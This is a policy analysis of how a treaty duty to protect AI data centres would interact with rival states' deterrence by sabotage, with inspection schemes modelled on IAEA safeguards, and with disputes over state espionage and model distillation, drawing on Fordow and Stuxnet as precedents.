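Growth in computing power explains the first result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 units of computing power and that its total doubles every year. A strike destroys 90 units and leaves 10. If the chip factories deliver on schedule, the country has 110 units a year later instead of 200, and 310 a year after that instead of 400. Its shortfall shrinks from 90% to less than 25% in two years, without any repairs.

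Destroying the factories prevents this recovery, but such strikes work best years before anyone has built a superintelligent model, when a government would have the least evidence to justify starting a war. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender already has most of the chips it needs.

In one case in the model, the defending government responds by giving 90% of the surviving computing power to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both data centres and factories. Weaker attacks can even backfire. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, might frighten the US government into giving the leading American developer more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

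Across all the scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The author roughly estimates that strikes in general would cause a delay of one to five years. Even that would require hitting several dozen targets, by a conservative count. This is fewer than the hundreds that the RAND critics expected, but a single target might contain several buildings and power connections that the attacker would have to hit separately. China would have a harder task because it would have more sites to destroy and less ability to reach them.

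These results may understate what sabotage could achieve. They cover only computing power, so they leave out the deaths of key staff, corrupted software and the slow damage of repeated cyberattacks. They also assume the defender keeps building at the planned rate, but private investors might refuse to fund data centres that a foreign air force was bombing.

Two other papers suggest that a rival's leverage will shrink even if nobody hardens their sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually allow developers to advance without huge data centres, leaving a rival no obvious target. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that as computing power grows, a state has less time to respond after it discovers a violation.

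### Consequences for a protection duty

If strikes can delay a project by only a year or two, hardening takes away less of a rival's leverage than MAIM's supporters fear. A country that can replace its data centres that quickly is already fairly well protected, and putting the chips under a mountain adds only a little. A duty to guard AI sites then does limited harm to deterrence, even if some governments use it to justify building underground. But if sabotage can stop a project for many years, hardening takes away valuable leverage, and a duty copied from the nuclear rules would permit hardening.

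The evidence so far falls between these cases. A one-year delay is almost useless to a government hoping to delay superintelligence for decades, but it could be decisive for a rival that is six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could gain some years in which states might arrange something more stable. The strike model is consistent with that modest claim, although it suggests that missiles would be an expensive way to gain the time.

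The model's author thinks that cyberattacks or economic pressure might still deter states where missiles would not, but nobody has a comparable estimate of what they could do. A rival would try these measures first, and SL4 and SL5 security would block many of the cyberattacks, while burying the site would not. Vetting and isolated networks may therefore deprive a rival of more of the leverage it would actually use than a bunker would, even though the bunker looks more alarming in a satellite photograph. Even if drafters excluded bunkers from the duty, MAIM's supporters could still have their main complaint.

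Capping required security at SL3 would do more to satisfy them, but governments would find the cap hard to accept. The ABM Treaty left each side exposed to attack, but each could retaliate in kind. A government that accepted a cap on AI security would leave its most valuable models within reach of foreign spies, who would keep whatever they took.

Mazarr proposes the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its sites until an attack looked pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see strong protection as a reason for both sides to relax, and recommend deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

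Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving as he expects, gradually and unevenly, through so many small advances that no state gets the chance to dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one within months or years. A rival that can no longer interfere with an AI site loses little if Mazarr is right, but if he is wrong, it may find out about a breakout when its only possible response is war.

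Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspection will eventually supplement spying and sabotage, which might allow them to accept somewhat stronger security. Inspectors could do much of the spies' work at a well-guarded site, but if they found a breakout under way, the rival would still need a way to stop it.

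## The case that protection must come with inspection

A government can learn what happens inside a rival's AI site through spies or inspectors. Supporters of the third position think a guarded site reassures a rival only if the rival can find out what happens inside. They accept the strong physical protection that worries MAIM's supporters. But they doubt that a published rule about protection would reassure anyone by itself, because a government planning a breakout would follow the rule too.

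Guards have never had to provide this reassurance in the nuclear field, where governments rely on the IAEA's safeguards instead.

### How safeguards lead to a judgement

The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly safeguards cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, chooses suitable measures, carries them out and draws a conclusion.

The state declares its nuclear material and describes its facilities. Inspectors compare each facility with its description to confirm that the description is complete and that nobody has misused the facility.

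The next step is accounting, which the IAEA compares to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's books against the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material itself. For example, a plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors find 104.8 kg, the difference may be measurement error or residue in the pipes. If they find 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

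Inspectors can't watch the plutonium all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container since the last visit. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, and the agency also has almost 300 unattended monitoring systems, some of which send data to its headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors may also take environmental samples, in which tiny traces can reveal highly enriched uranium that the state never declared.

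The strength of the IAEA's conclusion varies by state. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. All these states had accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) reports similar results for 2025, with 75 states in the first group and 63 still under evaluation. If a state withholds access, the agency may be unable to rule out diversion at all, as it warned Iran in January (IAEA, 2026).

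A state that wanted to turn declared nuclear material into a bomb would have to break seals, falsify accounts or expel inspectors. Other governments would therefore probably get some warning, even though inspections can't show what a state intends to do next year.

### Counterparts for AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates how long governments would need to design and introduce each tool for a similar system. The table matches some of these tools to nuclear measures.

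| Nuclear measure | What inspectors learn | Nearest AI counterpart | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the state says it has | Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Material accounting | Whether anything is missing | Count of chips by unique identifier | Under 1 year |
| Material accounting | Whether the declared use is true | Re-running samples of the declared computing | 1–5 years |
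| Cameras and detectors | Whether anyone has moved material | Jointly monitored perimeter and entrances | Under 2 years |
| Seals | Whether anyone has opened a container | Tamper-evident chips or casings | 1–5 years |
| Environmental samples | Traces of undeclared activity | None | None |

The estimates assume that governments want verification as badly as the United States wanted security after 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

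AI inspectors have no equivalent of environmental sampling, which is a serious gap. Enriched uranium leaves traces, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted from prohibited computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms control depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to read a model's abilities and aims from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

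### Counting chips and watching the doors

The simplest scheme in the survey needs no new technology. Governments declare their data centres and register the chips inside. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras. Everything that enters or leaves passes through a few entrances, which both sides monitor, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at some missile plants under the START treaty.

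This arrangement depends on physical protection. A fence that stops thieves from taking chips out also stops the owner from moving them to a secret site, if someone else is watching the gate. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras are probably good enough for this if both sides can monitor them. Protecting model weights requires much stronger security, which an inspector would also find harder to verify.

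Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing just from knowing where they are. The operator could keep a record of every job, detailed enough for inspectors to repeat small parts of the job in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator said. Inspectors could also watch power consumption, but an operator might disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20% slower.

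Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Inspectors would confirm that the operator had split the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code. But the limits would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and a new training method might get around them.

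*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several independent methods so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The non-technical methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods still need substantial research, and a determined state could probably get around current versions. Governments could start using the non-technical methods much sooner, but their success depends on whether staff are willing to talk or able to lie convincingly.

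### Belfield's staged scheme

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could build up to international inspection, starting with rules at home:

1. Developers notify their government before the largest training runs and later submit risk assessments.
2. They report on their physical, computer and staff security, which has to become stricter as models become more dangerous. Belfield suggests RAND's levels as a possible scale.
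3. Auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised reports of how much the chips are in use. Inspectors may later visit to check that the reports are true.
4. Developers share the results of safety tests, and regulators may eventually decide whether a model can go on sale.

The usage reports in the third stage don't have to expose the developer's work. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

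An International AI Agency would then bring these national systems together. It would grow out of cooperation between the government institutes that test AI models. These institutes would first evaluate models and agree on common standards. Next, the agency would check whether companies had kept their published promises and try out remote monitoring. Visits to data centres would come last. To encourage governments to join, members would sell the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant.

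Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

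Belfield's scheme would do less to calm a rivalry between the United States and China. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip export controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Allies could then reassure one another, but the Chinese government, which has the most reason to fear an American breakout, would have no inspectors at American sites.

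### What an inspector could conclude

Suppose a government declares an AI site with 50,000 chips in 1,000 racks. The government shares control of the cameras and scanners at the site's only goods entrance with an international agency that its rival trusts. Every chip has a unique identifier.

An inspector starts by examining 60 randomly chosen racks. If the owner has swapped or altered the chips in 50 racks, the inspector has about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of them. If the owner has done this in only 10, the chance is about 46%, but those racks contain 1% of the site's computing power. Random checks are therefore well suited to detecting a breakout, which would presumably need a large share of the chips.

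The inspector then reads the power meter. According to the survey, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 130 megawatts, so 50,000 should use about 65. A reading of 78 megawatts would suggest that the building holds 10,000 undeclared chips. The comparison is less reliable if the site mixes older and newer chips.

These checks and the entrance records would let the inspector conclude that the declared chips are present, that few have left and that the site has few undeclared ones, none of which the inspector could establish from satellite images.

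To judge breakout, the inspector also has to know what the chips have been doing. In a 30-day month, 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours. Suppose the inspector can confirm the operator's records for 90% of this time, leaving 3.6 million chip-hours a month unexplained. If training a model powerful enough for a breakout took 30 million chip-hours, the operator would need more than eight months to do it in secret. If the government expelled the inspectors and used every chip, it would need only 25 days.

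Both periods resemble the breakout times that nuclear analysts calculate. The first suggests that inspection could make secret cheating slow. The second is the short warning a rival would get of open cheating. Cutting power to most of the chips in advance would not lengthen that warning much unless the inspectors could also stop the owner from switching them back on.

The 30 million chip-hours figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because no government knows the real number and better training methods would keep reducing it. A breakout might not even need a large training run. If thousands of copies of an existing model were working on AI research, the operator could truthfully record this as internal use. The inspector could confirm every entry and still not know whether the research was about to give the government a decisive lead.

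### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors at a declared site learn nothing about a hidden one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as dangerous projects come to need less computing power. Governments would find it easier to track new chips and control those already under inspection than to find hidden ones.

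Epoch AI, a research group, has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments could find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A government might therefore hide 50,000 chips by dividing them among ten ordinary-looking buildings.

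Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and Thiergart, would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and building another in secret would be very difficult. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to find hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, and those chips would soon be out of date. But governments would have to set up this tracking before a rival had hidden enough chips for a breakout.

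### Locking weights into hardware

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes using one device for both protection and verification. This "secure weight module" would be a tamper-resistant box that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them inside. Users could send in questions and receive answers, but the hardware would have no command for copying out the weights. An outsider could check cryptographically that the module was genuine and correctly configured before anyone loaded a model.

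A government could then make a promise that others could test, for example, to run a dangerous model only in 200 modules at a declared site. Inspectors would confirm that the modules were genuine and that nobody had moved them. The modules would run only finished models, so the owner could not use them for further training.

The complete module is probably several years from production. Making it resistant to the most capable states could by itself take 18 months to four years. Governments would also have to agree on who holds the cryptographic keys. The module would not prevent distillation.

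The module also can't show that the developer kept no other copy. The weights exist elsewhere before they go into the module, so the developer could keep a duplicate on an ordinary server. An intact seal on a container of plutonium is more informative, because the same plutonium can't also be somewhere else. The promise would reassure a rival only if inspectors followed the model from its training onward.

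### Inspection and the secrets it could expose

Protection depends partly on secrecy, so inspection might reveal weaknesses a site needs to hide. Under Principle L of the nuclear rules, states should keep such details confidential, and even the findings of the IAEA's voluntary IPPAS reviews are confidential.

Inspection conflicts less with keeping guard and alarm details secret than it might seem. A safeguards inspector has to know whether plutonium is missing but doesn't need to know when the guards change shifts. An AI inspector could likewise count chips without seeing the alarm plans, although anyone who visits a building regularly will learn something about its defences.

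Security and inspection conflict more over models. A nuclear inspector can weigh a container of plutonium without being able to remove any, but an AI inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them. In some futures that Scher and Thiergart consider, a government would consider its AI code and weights as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons. It would be reluctant to show them to inspectors from the country it most suspected of trying to steal them.

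One solution is managed access, in which the host and the inspectors agree in advance on what the inspectors may see. The IAEA's model Additional Protocol lets a state request this to protect its physical security or commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. Belfield's version for AI would restrict visits to the largest data centres and let inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. *AI Security Priorities* suggests vetted assessors and strict rules on handling data, but warns that companies should not be able to use secrecy to block an assessment.

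Managed access is the most mature of the solutions. More than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations are under safeguards, so guarded sites can admit inspectors regularly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes gaining experience through export controls, for example by inspecting foreign data centres over video, a method it calls relatively established.

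Another solution is to limit what inspectors can report. A tight cap on outgoing data, like the one on the SL5 draft's weight enclaves, would make it impractical for inspectors to smuggle out a model's weights. But a description of a gap in the guard patrols, or of a valuable training method, might fit in a short message. A safer system would allow only fixed answers to questions such as whether the chips' activity matched the operator's records, but the rival would then have to trust whatever produced the answers.

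Trusted software could inspect a site's secrets and release only a conclusion. Several recent designs could supply parts of such a system. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a training-run record that a verifier can later challenge, containing compact fingerprints of the model and data at each step. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses secure hardware to sign a model's output, so that a regulator can confirm which model produced it from which inputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) records fingerprints of all data passing between a data centre and the outside world. This would be useful at a site with customers but would reveal little about research at an isolated one.

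These technical designs do not prove that rival governments would trust the results. Baker and colleagues found that developers had yet to build or rigorously test many of the technologies that such checks require. Some chips can already run programs in a protected area, but it is unclear whether this protection would withstand a state with physical access to them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre both sides trusted would take one to six years. Experts from both countries would have to examine its hardware closely, and Ding's history of nuclear assistance suggests that fear of exposing secrets could prevent such cooperation.

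Governments could start sooner by relying more on people. The trusted data centre could, for instance, use ordinary chips if it sharply limited outgoing data and employed staff who had little contact with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart think greater access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted to reassure a rival soon would therefore have to let foreign inspectors closer to its models than if it could wait for better equipment.

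## Whether the rules can work when the likely thief is a rival state

A treaty would need the signature of the government with the most reason to steal an American model. The foreign inspectors at an AI site might therefore work for the same government as the spies its guards have to keep out. Nuclear security mostly avoids this problem because operators defend their plants against thieves, terrorists and disloyal staff, and leave hostile governments to the armed forces. AI security has no such division of labour, because RAND and the SL5 Task Force define their highest security level by the state attackers it has to stop.

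### Who defends a reactor against a foreign government

In 1966, a Florida power company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, to consider the danger over the plant's expected life, from 1970 to 2011. The Commission refused, as was its usual practice, and in September 1967 it made that practice a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13.

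The regulation is still in force under the Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts licence applicants from providing measures specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person". The exemption covers sabotage as well as bombing. Power plant operators must still defend against armed intruders, so they can't leave every dangerous attacker to the army. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeated the exemption for other kinds of licence in 2007, six years after the attacks of 11 September.

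In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Siegel's challenge and accepted the Commission's reasons for not requiring reactor applicants to protect against attack by a foreign enemy. The Commission argued that a company can't predict how such an enemy will attack, that no practicable reactor design could withstand the full range of modern weapons, and that Americans rely on their armed forces for that defence and share the risk as a nation. It added that much of the relevant information is secret and that it did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. The judges thought Congress expected an applicant to prove a plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have by 1984.

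International guidance divides the work similarly, but by the attacker's strength rather than allegiance. Under the IAEA's 2021 guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, each state sets a limit on how strong an attacker an operator should have to face. The design basis threat describes only attackers below that limit. The state is mainly responsible for stronger ones, though the operator may have to help. The guide's examples of likely adversaries are terrorists, other criminals and extremists.

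Strength is the more practical test, because an operator often can't tell whom an attacker works for. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* describes how three hijackers made an airliner circle the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1972 and threatened to crash it into the plant, which suspended operations. A crash would have done the same damage if the hijackers had been Soviet agents. Hackers are even harder to identify, and some alternate between working for criminals and governments.

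### Why an AI developer can't leave states to the army

Fighter aircraft can intercept a bomber on its way to a reactor, but the military does not guard a developer's network against foreign hackers or protect an engineer with debts from recruitment by a foreign agent. The government can warn the developer, share intelligence and perhaps help to vet staff. But the developer runs the network and hires the engineers, so it has to provide most of the defence itself.

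The threat of retaliation also protects a reactor better than it protects model weights. Cuba would have expected a devastating response to an air raid on Florida, but a government that copies model weights may expect none, because the owner may never find out.

The Commission's worry about cost does apply to AI. Few companies could afford to defend every data centre against the world's best intelligence services, and requiring it might stifle the industry, as the Commission feared for nuclear power. But that is a reason to require the strictest protection only at the few sites with the most dangerous models. An AI treaty that copied 10 CFR 50.13 would excuse developers from defending against the attackers most able to steal those models.

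### What a rival would be signing

Each government would have a duty to protect AI sites at home, as under Article 2A of the Amended Convention, so the duty would not oblige China to stop spying on American sites. The United States and China would each have to keep the other's spies out of its own laboratories, which both already want to do.

The United States also doesn't need a treaty to keep Chinese spies out. If China refused to sign, American developers could still adopt SL5, and China would lose its access anyway. By signing, China would mainly give up the argument that a sealed American laboratory is a provocation, along with some of the justification for attacking it. That would be a small concession if Chinese officials doubted they would ever want to attack, but a large one if they accepted the reasoning behind MAIM.

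A counterpart to Article 7 would be a harder concession, because no government is likely to prosecute its own intelligence officers for stealing weights under orders. States have long accepted this contradiction, imprisoning foreign spies while employing their own. In 2015, the American and Chinese governments each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. A leading AI model is both a trade secret and a national security target, so a state that made a similar promise could easily excuse stealing one as national security spying.

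China might therefore sign a treaty requiring it to guard its own sites, and perhaps to punish criminals who steal weights. A promise by either China or the United States to stop its own spies would be much less believable.

### Do the two governments agree on what theft is?

The best available evidence on this question is the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made its own accusation in April. In September, three American security agencies described distillation as "the core — not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy,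 as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, according to the Associated Press (2026). It said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

The two governments were closer in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

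Both sides accept that theft of intellectual property is wrong, but they disagree about what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and its forms vary widely. In one case, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and published a paper about it. They may have broken OpenAI's terms of use, but they worked openly. Distilling a model through thousands of accounts in false names is much closer to fraud.

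China's complaint of double standards is weaker. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies had published those models for others to use.

A treaty that counted distillation as theft would probably fail at once. One that covered only the unauthorised copying of weights would have a better chance, since Chinese officials have defended distillation but not break-ins. However, it might disappoint Washington. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, although two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one of several factors.

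Even a narrow definition would not keep the dispute entirely out of the treaty. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to protect a model's outputs as well as its weights, because a competitor could use the outputs to distil the model. A model on an isolated network has no outside customers, so nobody outside can distil it. American officials could call the isolation a defence against theft, but Chinese officials would see that it also ends a practice they consider legitimate.

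### The laboratory that SL5 protects and MAIM threatens

The conflict is sharpest at a laboratory where AI systems are close to doing all the research themselves. Thiergart and colleagues name such a laboratory as a primary use for SL5. They expect hostile states to want its capabilities or to want to stop rivals from acquiring them, and they want security that protects the laboratory's operations as well as its secrets.

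Hendrycks and Khoja would deter the same research. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help. Such research is therefore both the best reason to give a laboratory the strongest possible security and the best reason for a rival to break in.

Here the rival could understand the laboratory's purpose in posting guards and object to it, so explaining that purpose through a shared standard can't settle the dispute. In the earlier examples, the problem was that a rival might mistake an ordinary precaution for preparation for a breakout.

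The problem is also near-term. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028 and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank infers from their letter that the companies are close to full automation.

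The two positions leave a little room for compromise. The laboratory Thiergart and colleagues describe is still approaching full automation, and Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish full automation from today's research, in which AI assists people. Governments could in principle agree that a laboratory may have the strongest protection as long as people still direct the research. But a laboratory behind SL5 security could let AI take over that direction without outsiders noticing, and an inspector who saw only the chips' work records might miss the change too.

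Weaker security is also a poor answer. SL3 is supposed to stop terrorists but leave a leading intelligence service some chance of getting through, and every other capable state would have the same chance. As a laboratory gets closer to automating its research, a thief could do more harm with its models, so the need for protection grows along with the rival's wish to interfere.

An agreement about the research would address the rival's actual objection. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. If each government had good evidence that the other would not fully automate AI research without warning, it would be less alarmed by strong security at the other's laboratories. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach than one requiring sites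 to hire guards.

### Would Stuxnet be a crime under these rules?

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The Amended Convention could not have applied, because the offence of attacking a nuclear facility took effect only in 2016 and Iran has never joined. But Stuxnet is still a good test of how such rules treat covert sabotage by a state.

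A prosecutor would have trouble proving that the offender intended serious harm through radiation or knew it was likely, as Article 7 requires. The people behind Stuxnet apparently wanted to break centrifuges, and nobody has reported a harmful release from the plant. If broken centrifuges were all they intended and expected, they probably would not have committed this offence.

If the worm had instead been likely to spread radioactive material, whether using it was a crime would have depended on who used it. A military hacker could claim the Amended Convention's exclusion for official military duties. A civilian intelligence officer would have a weaker claim, and a bribed technician who carried an infected drive into the plant would have almost none. Many states employ hackers in both their armed forces and civilian agencies, so whether the same operation was a crime could depend on which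 office ran it.

The exclusion applies only if other international rules govern the conduct, which is awkward for governments that like to keep their options open. Governments disagree about how international law applies to cyber operations that damage equipment without killing anyone. A government that denied that any international rule governed its worm would undermine its claim to the exclusion.

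Even a clear offence would be hard to punish. The duty to prosecute or extradite falls on the country where the suspect is, and state hackers are usually in the country they work for, so in practice the rule would catch a technician at the site rather than the hackers.

If an AI treaty replaced the radiation requirement with danger to the public, it would cover some state operations and not others. Corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly would not be an offence, whoever did it. Planting a hidden instruction in a model that runs a power grid would be an offence for a civilian but perhaps not for a soldier. Copying weights would be an offence even if it endangered nobody, because the nuclear rule on theft has no radiation requirement, so the treaty would apply to a civilian spy who stole a model.

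This arrangement would suit MAIM's supporters better than developers, because the treaty's criminal provisions would not cover some of the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A site's owner would still be free to keep saboteurs out. The arrangement might also make the treaty easier for rivals to sign.

### Three ways to write the duty

Negotiators could limit the duty to guarding against attackers who don't work for a state, extend it to theft by states but not attacks by them, or say nothing about who the attacker is. The table shows what an AI site would have to guard against in each case.

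| Event | Non-state attackers only | State theft but not state attack | Silent on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang copies the weights | Required | Required | Required |
| A foreign intelligence service copies the weights | Not required | Required | Each state decides |
| A foreign intelligence service corrupts a training run | Not required | Not required, though the same measures would often stop it | Each state decides |
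| A foreign air force bombs the site | Not required | Not required | Each state decides |

A duty limited to non-state attackers would be the easiest for a rival to accept, and it would follow the division of labour in the nuclear rules. SL3 would roughly satisfy it. But developers would still fear foreign spies, and any developer that went beyond SL3 to stop them could not cite the treaty as the reason. Suppose a rival starts with a 10% suspicion that a government is planning a breakout. If 80% of governments with such a plan would adopt SL5, and 20% of the others would do so for fear of spies, then seeing SL5 should raise the rival's suspicion to about 31%, even when the government is worried only about theft.

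Including state theft would remove much of that distrust if governments with ordinary aims complied. Vetting, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data would have an accepted purpose, while burial and air defence would not. Of the three versions, this one gives a rival the clearest way to tell protection from hardening. It also requires the rival to give up the most, because the rival would have to accept as legitimate the measures that keep out its spies and many of its saboteurs. A government that relied on MAIM would want something in return, most plausibly inspection.

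Rules that don't name the likely thief would be closest to the Amended Convention. Article 2A requires protection against theft and sabotage by anyone, and Principle G lets each state base its protection on its own view of the threat. This helped governments with very different enemies accept the same text, and it could do so again. But they would disagree again as soon as someone sealed a laboratory, because the treaty would support both an owner who called SL5 security a normal response to the threat and a rival who called it excessive.

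Negotiators could reduce that problem by specifying the attacker's strength but not nationality, much as the IAEA guide does with its threshold. They might require the most sensitive sites to withstand a team of 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, as RAND describes the attackers that SL4 should stop. That standard would cover routine operations by leading intelligence services, and China and the United States could both sign it without China admitting that it steals models or the United States accusing it of doing so. The figures would need regular revision, since AI tools let a small team do work that once required a large one.

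## What Iran's protected nuclear sites show

A government can always justify burying a site by saying it fears bombing. Iran gave this reason in 2009 for Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, but Western governments were not reassured. The Amended Convention, which Iran has never joined, would not have forbidden such a site. Iran's experience suggests that general acceptance of nuclear protection is not enough to make hardening look harmless.

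### Natanz and Fordow

Iran built its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, with two large underground halls for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. An exiled opposition group exposed the site in August 2002, before Iran had declared it to the IAEA. Inspectors first visited early the next year, and by 2009 they knew the plant well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that 3,936 centrifuges were enriching uranium there that November, and that inspectors had made 31 unannounced visits since March 2007. Their samples showed no enrichment above 5%, the range used for power-reactor fuel. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop all enrichment, whether above or below ground.

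Fordow is on a military base about 20 km north of Qom. It is reportedly at least 80 metres deep, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026). In a letter dated 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about a new plant. Four days later, the American, French and British leaders announced that they had given the agency evidence of a covert plant near Qom, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). President Obama said "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

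IAEA inspectors who visited in late October found that Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. That was too few to keep a large power reactor supplied. Between mid-November 2008 and the end of October 2009, Natanz produced 924 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. At the same rate per machine, 3,000 centrifuges would produce about 740 kg a year, containing half a tonne of uranium. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so Fordow would have taken about 40 years to make one year's fuel. But if Iran had fed the centrifuges with uranium already enriched at Natanz, they could have made enough material for a bomb in about a year.

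This is a good argument against Fordow as a fuel factory, but Iran did not describe it as one. In a letter of 28 October, Iran said that threats of attack had grown and that Natanz was among the targets. It said that its Passive Defence Organization had therefore handed over one of its protected sites for a "contingency enrichment plant", which would keep enrichment going if someone bombed Natanz. A reserve plant could well be small, but it could also be useful for a bomb, so Iran's explanation did not rule out what Western governments feared.

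Iran said its nuclear organisation had received the site in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Both could be true if another organisation had dug the tunnels, so the IAEA asked to see the original drawings and meet the designers.

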